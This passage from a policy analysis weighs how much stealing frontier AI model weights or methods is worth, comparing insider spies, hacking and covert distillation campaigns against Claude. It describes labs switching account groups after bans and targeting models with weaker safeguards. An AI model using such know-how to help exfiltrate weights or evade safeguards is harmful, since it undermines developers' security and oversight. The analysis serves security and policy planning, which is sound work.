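In cybersecurity, by contrast, Barry found in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 scored about as well as closed models had six to seven months earlier. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, estimated a gap of four to seven months for the earlier GLM-5.2, down from six to ten months for previous open-weight models. In May 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put China six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026).

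Public tests may understate the gap. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 tests and found a gap of four to six months on those with public questions, but eight to ten months on those with private ones. This may be because some developers trained their models on the public questions or very similar ones.

Suppose the receiver needs two months to obtain each model's weights and get the model running, and the company releases a new model every six months. The table shows how the gap changes the value of a theft, measured as the expected number of months in which the receiver has a better model than it could download for free.

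| Gap to open-weight models | One stolen model | Weak controls (10.4 models) | Moderate (2.2) | Strict (1.4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1 month | 10 | 2.2 | 1.4 |
| 6 months | 4 months | 42 | 8.8 | 5.7 |
| 12 months | 10 months | 66 | 17 | 13 |

With a three-month gap, even the long supply gives the receiver an advantage for only one month in six. With a 12-month gap, the advantage is continuous because each stolen model is still better than the free ones when its replacement arrives. A state that wants to stay ahead of the free models needs a continuing supply more when the gap is short, but gains less from it.

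Speed matters more when the gap is short. With a three-month gap, a receiver who cut the delay from two months to one would double the value of each theft. With a 12-month gap, the same improvement would add only a tenth.

The table understates the value of a model stolen before its release. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, but most customers could not use a model of that class until Fable 5 came out on 9 June. Someone who stole Mythos Preview on the day of the announcement would have had two months on top of the usual gap, and someone who stole it during testing would have had longer. But a stolen model would add less if the state already had access to private models better than the open-weight ones. This is possible because, as Raschka notes, laboratories may reach these scores before they release anything.

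If better methods still halve computing needs every eight months, a rival whose methods are eight months out of date needs twice as many chips to train an equally good model. A source who kept that rival's methods current with a continuing supply of insights would be worth roughly as much as doubling its chips, as long as the methods worked on its computers.

### Copying a model by asking it questions

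A rival can also imitate a model without stealing the weights. In distillation, a developer sends a strong model a very large number of questions and trains another model on its answers. Developers often do this with their own models to make smaller and cheaper ones. But Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes covert distillation campaigns against its Claude models by seven laboratories based in China, and gives counts for five of them. Anthropic says it discovered and disrupted these campaigns after February 2026.

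| Laboratory | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 |

These are Anthropic's findings about its own competitors. The other two laboratories worked less directly. According to Anthropic, SenseTime bought records of other people's conversations with Claude, and MiniMax set up a service that resold access to American models, apparently to collect such records.

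Alibaba's campaign comes close to the continuing supply a spy would provide. It targeted Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic says their answers helped train three successive Alibaba models, Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. When Anthropic banned a group of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another group.

In the formula, a is close to 1 for any model on public sale, because customers can query each new one. If the rival is discovered, it loses some accounts, which are much easier to replace than a trusted employee. Nobody inside the company has to risk prison.

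But the result is a different model that has learned some of the original's abilities. Companies can also make the answers less useful for copying. Anthropic now has Claude summarize its reasoning instead of showing it in full, and it has stronger filters on Fable, its best model on general sale. Zhipu tried to copy Fable's cybersecurity skills, gave up, and turned to Opus 4.6 and another American company's model because it thought their safeguards were weaker. Anthropic had seen no attempts to copy Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which the general public cannot use.

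An insider is therefore most valuable for what a customer can't get, such as the exact weights, a model still in testing, or the method that produced it. The better the public route works, the less a state gains by also running a spy. Spying becomes more attractive if companies close that route or keep their best models for selected customers.

Distillation also helps explain why the gap is short. Moonshot makes the leading open-weight model and, according to Anthropic, trained its models on Claude's answers. If the new defences work, open-weight models might fall further behind, and a stolen model would keep its value longer.

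### Does delay still help?

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, has proposed that a company should aim for an 80 to 90 per cent chance that even a top-priority Chinese effort would fail to steal its weights within two years. He considers this roughly equivalent to RAND's SL5. He thinks a company would strongly want this protection by the time AI makes AI research ten times faster, and would want it for algorithmic insights too soon afterwards.

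One person with experience in formal security work replied that nobody could protect a file in daily use that well for two years. He also expected companies to refuse the isolation and supplier checks that RAND describes, and to adopt something weaker under the same name.

At the recent pace, OpenAI or Anthropic would replace its best model about ten times in two years. A model that took a thief two years to copy would by then be far worse than the free ones. But an operation that first succeeded after two years would steal whatever model was best at that point, so the benefit of delaying it depends on what happens after the first theft.

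People who doubt the value of delay think a lasting insider makes it nearly worthless. They argue that the state waits only once, while it finds a source and the source gains access, and that the source then keeps supplying new models.

The earlier cases give an idea of how much this matters. Suppose a state needs two years to get its first model, receives each later one as soon as it is ready, and needs another two years to replace a source who is caught. With weak controls, it would have the company's current best model for about 5.2 years between waits. The company would have its best model to itself only 28 per cent of the time, compared with 65 per cent under moderate controls and 74 per cent under strict ones. If the state already has a source in place when the company improves its defences, it may not have to wait at all.

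The opposing view is that a large theft can cut off the supply of later models. *AI 2027*, a scenario from 2025, follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company whose rivals are three to nine months behind. China has sources inside the company and learns its methods, but it steals the weights of only one model, Agent-2. OpenBrain then closes many of the fast connections out of its data centres. A similar theft of the next model, Agent-3, a file of about ten terabytes, would now take more than three months. American intelligence agencies are also watching for another attempt.

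Even if nobody noticed the second theft, three months might be long enough for the stolen file to lose most of its value. At Raschka's gap of 93 days, the file would arrive at about the same time as an equally good free model.

A company's reaction to a theft can greatly shorten a long supply. Suppose that after a theft, the weak case changes to a = 0.5, with d = 0.3 for each further delivery. The expected number of models from then on, including the stolen one, falls from about 10 to 1.5. Investigators might also find the source while working out how the theft happened.

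The scenario is fiction, and someone who worked on it later said that including a second theft had been a toss-up. It was left out because OpenBrain and the government could quickly make another theft much harder, and because China was by then only two or three months behind, so it would gain little for the extra effort. Someone who commented on a draft thought a second theft was more likely, because models had become smaller than expected, better compression might shrink stolen files further, and distillation offered another way to copy a model.

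In a later scenario, AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, China has spies in each of the leading American companies. They tell the government what Agent-2 can do, and hackers then take the weights in a theft that is "not subtle". A spy who only reports which model is worth stealing takes much less risk than one who moves the weights. The company would know about the theft and might tighten its security, but it would be looking for hackers, and the spy could stay to report on the next model.

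People who defend delay also argue that a late or interrupted supply leaves the company with part of its lead. If a new model appeared every six months and reached the rival four months later, the company would have its newest model to itself for four months out of every six. If the source could take only every second model, but took it at once, the company would have its newest model to itself half the time.

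This helps more when AI is improving faster. Four months may be a small advantage in an ordinary year, but if AI systems were making research ten times faster, four months could bring more than three years of progress at the old rate. Spies would also have time for only a few long operations before the models became extremely powerful, so a single theft at the right moment might matter as much as years of supply.

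The two sides disagree mainly about whether a state has to overcome the company's defences only once or again for each model. The company can force the state to start again for each model's weights by drawing up a new access list, requiring approval for every copy and limiting outgoing data. This preserves some lead time even with a spy on the staff.

The sceptics have the better argument about insights, because Dana can pass on a new training method from memory the day she hears about it. Most of the remaining delay is the time the rival's engineers need to make the method work.
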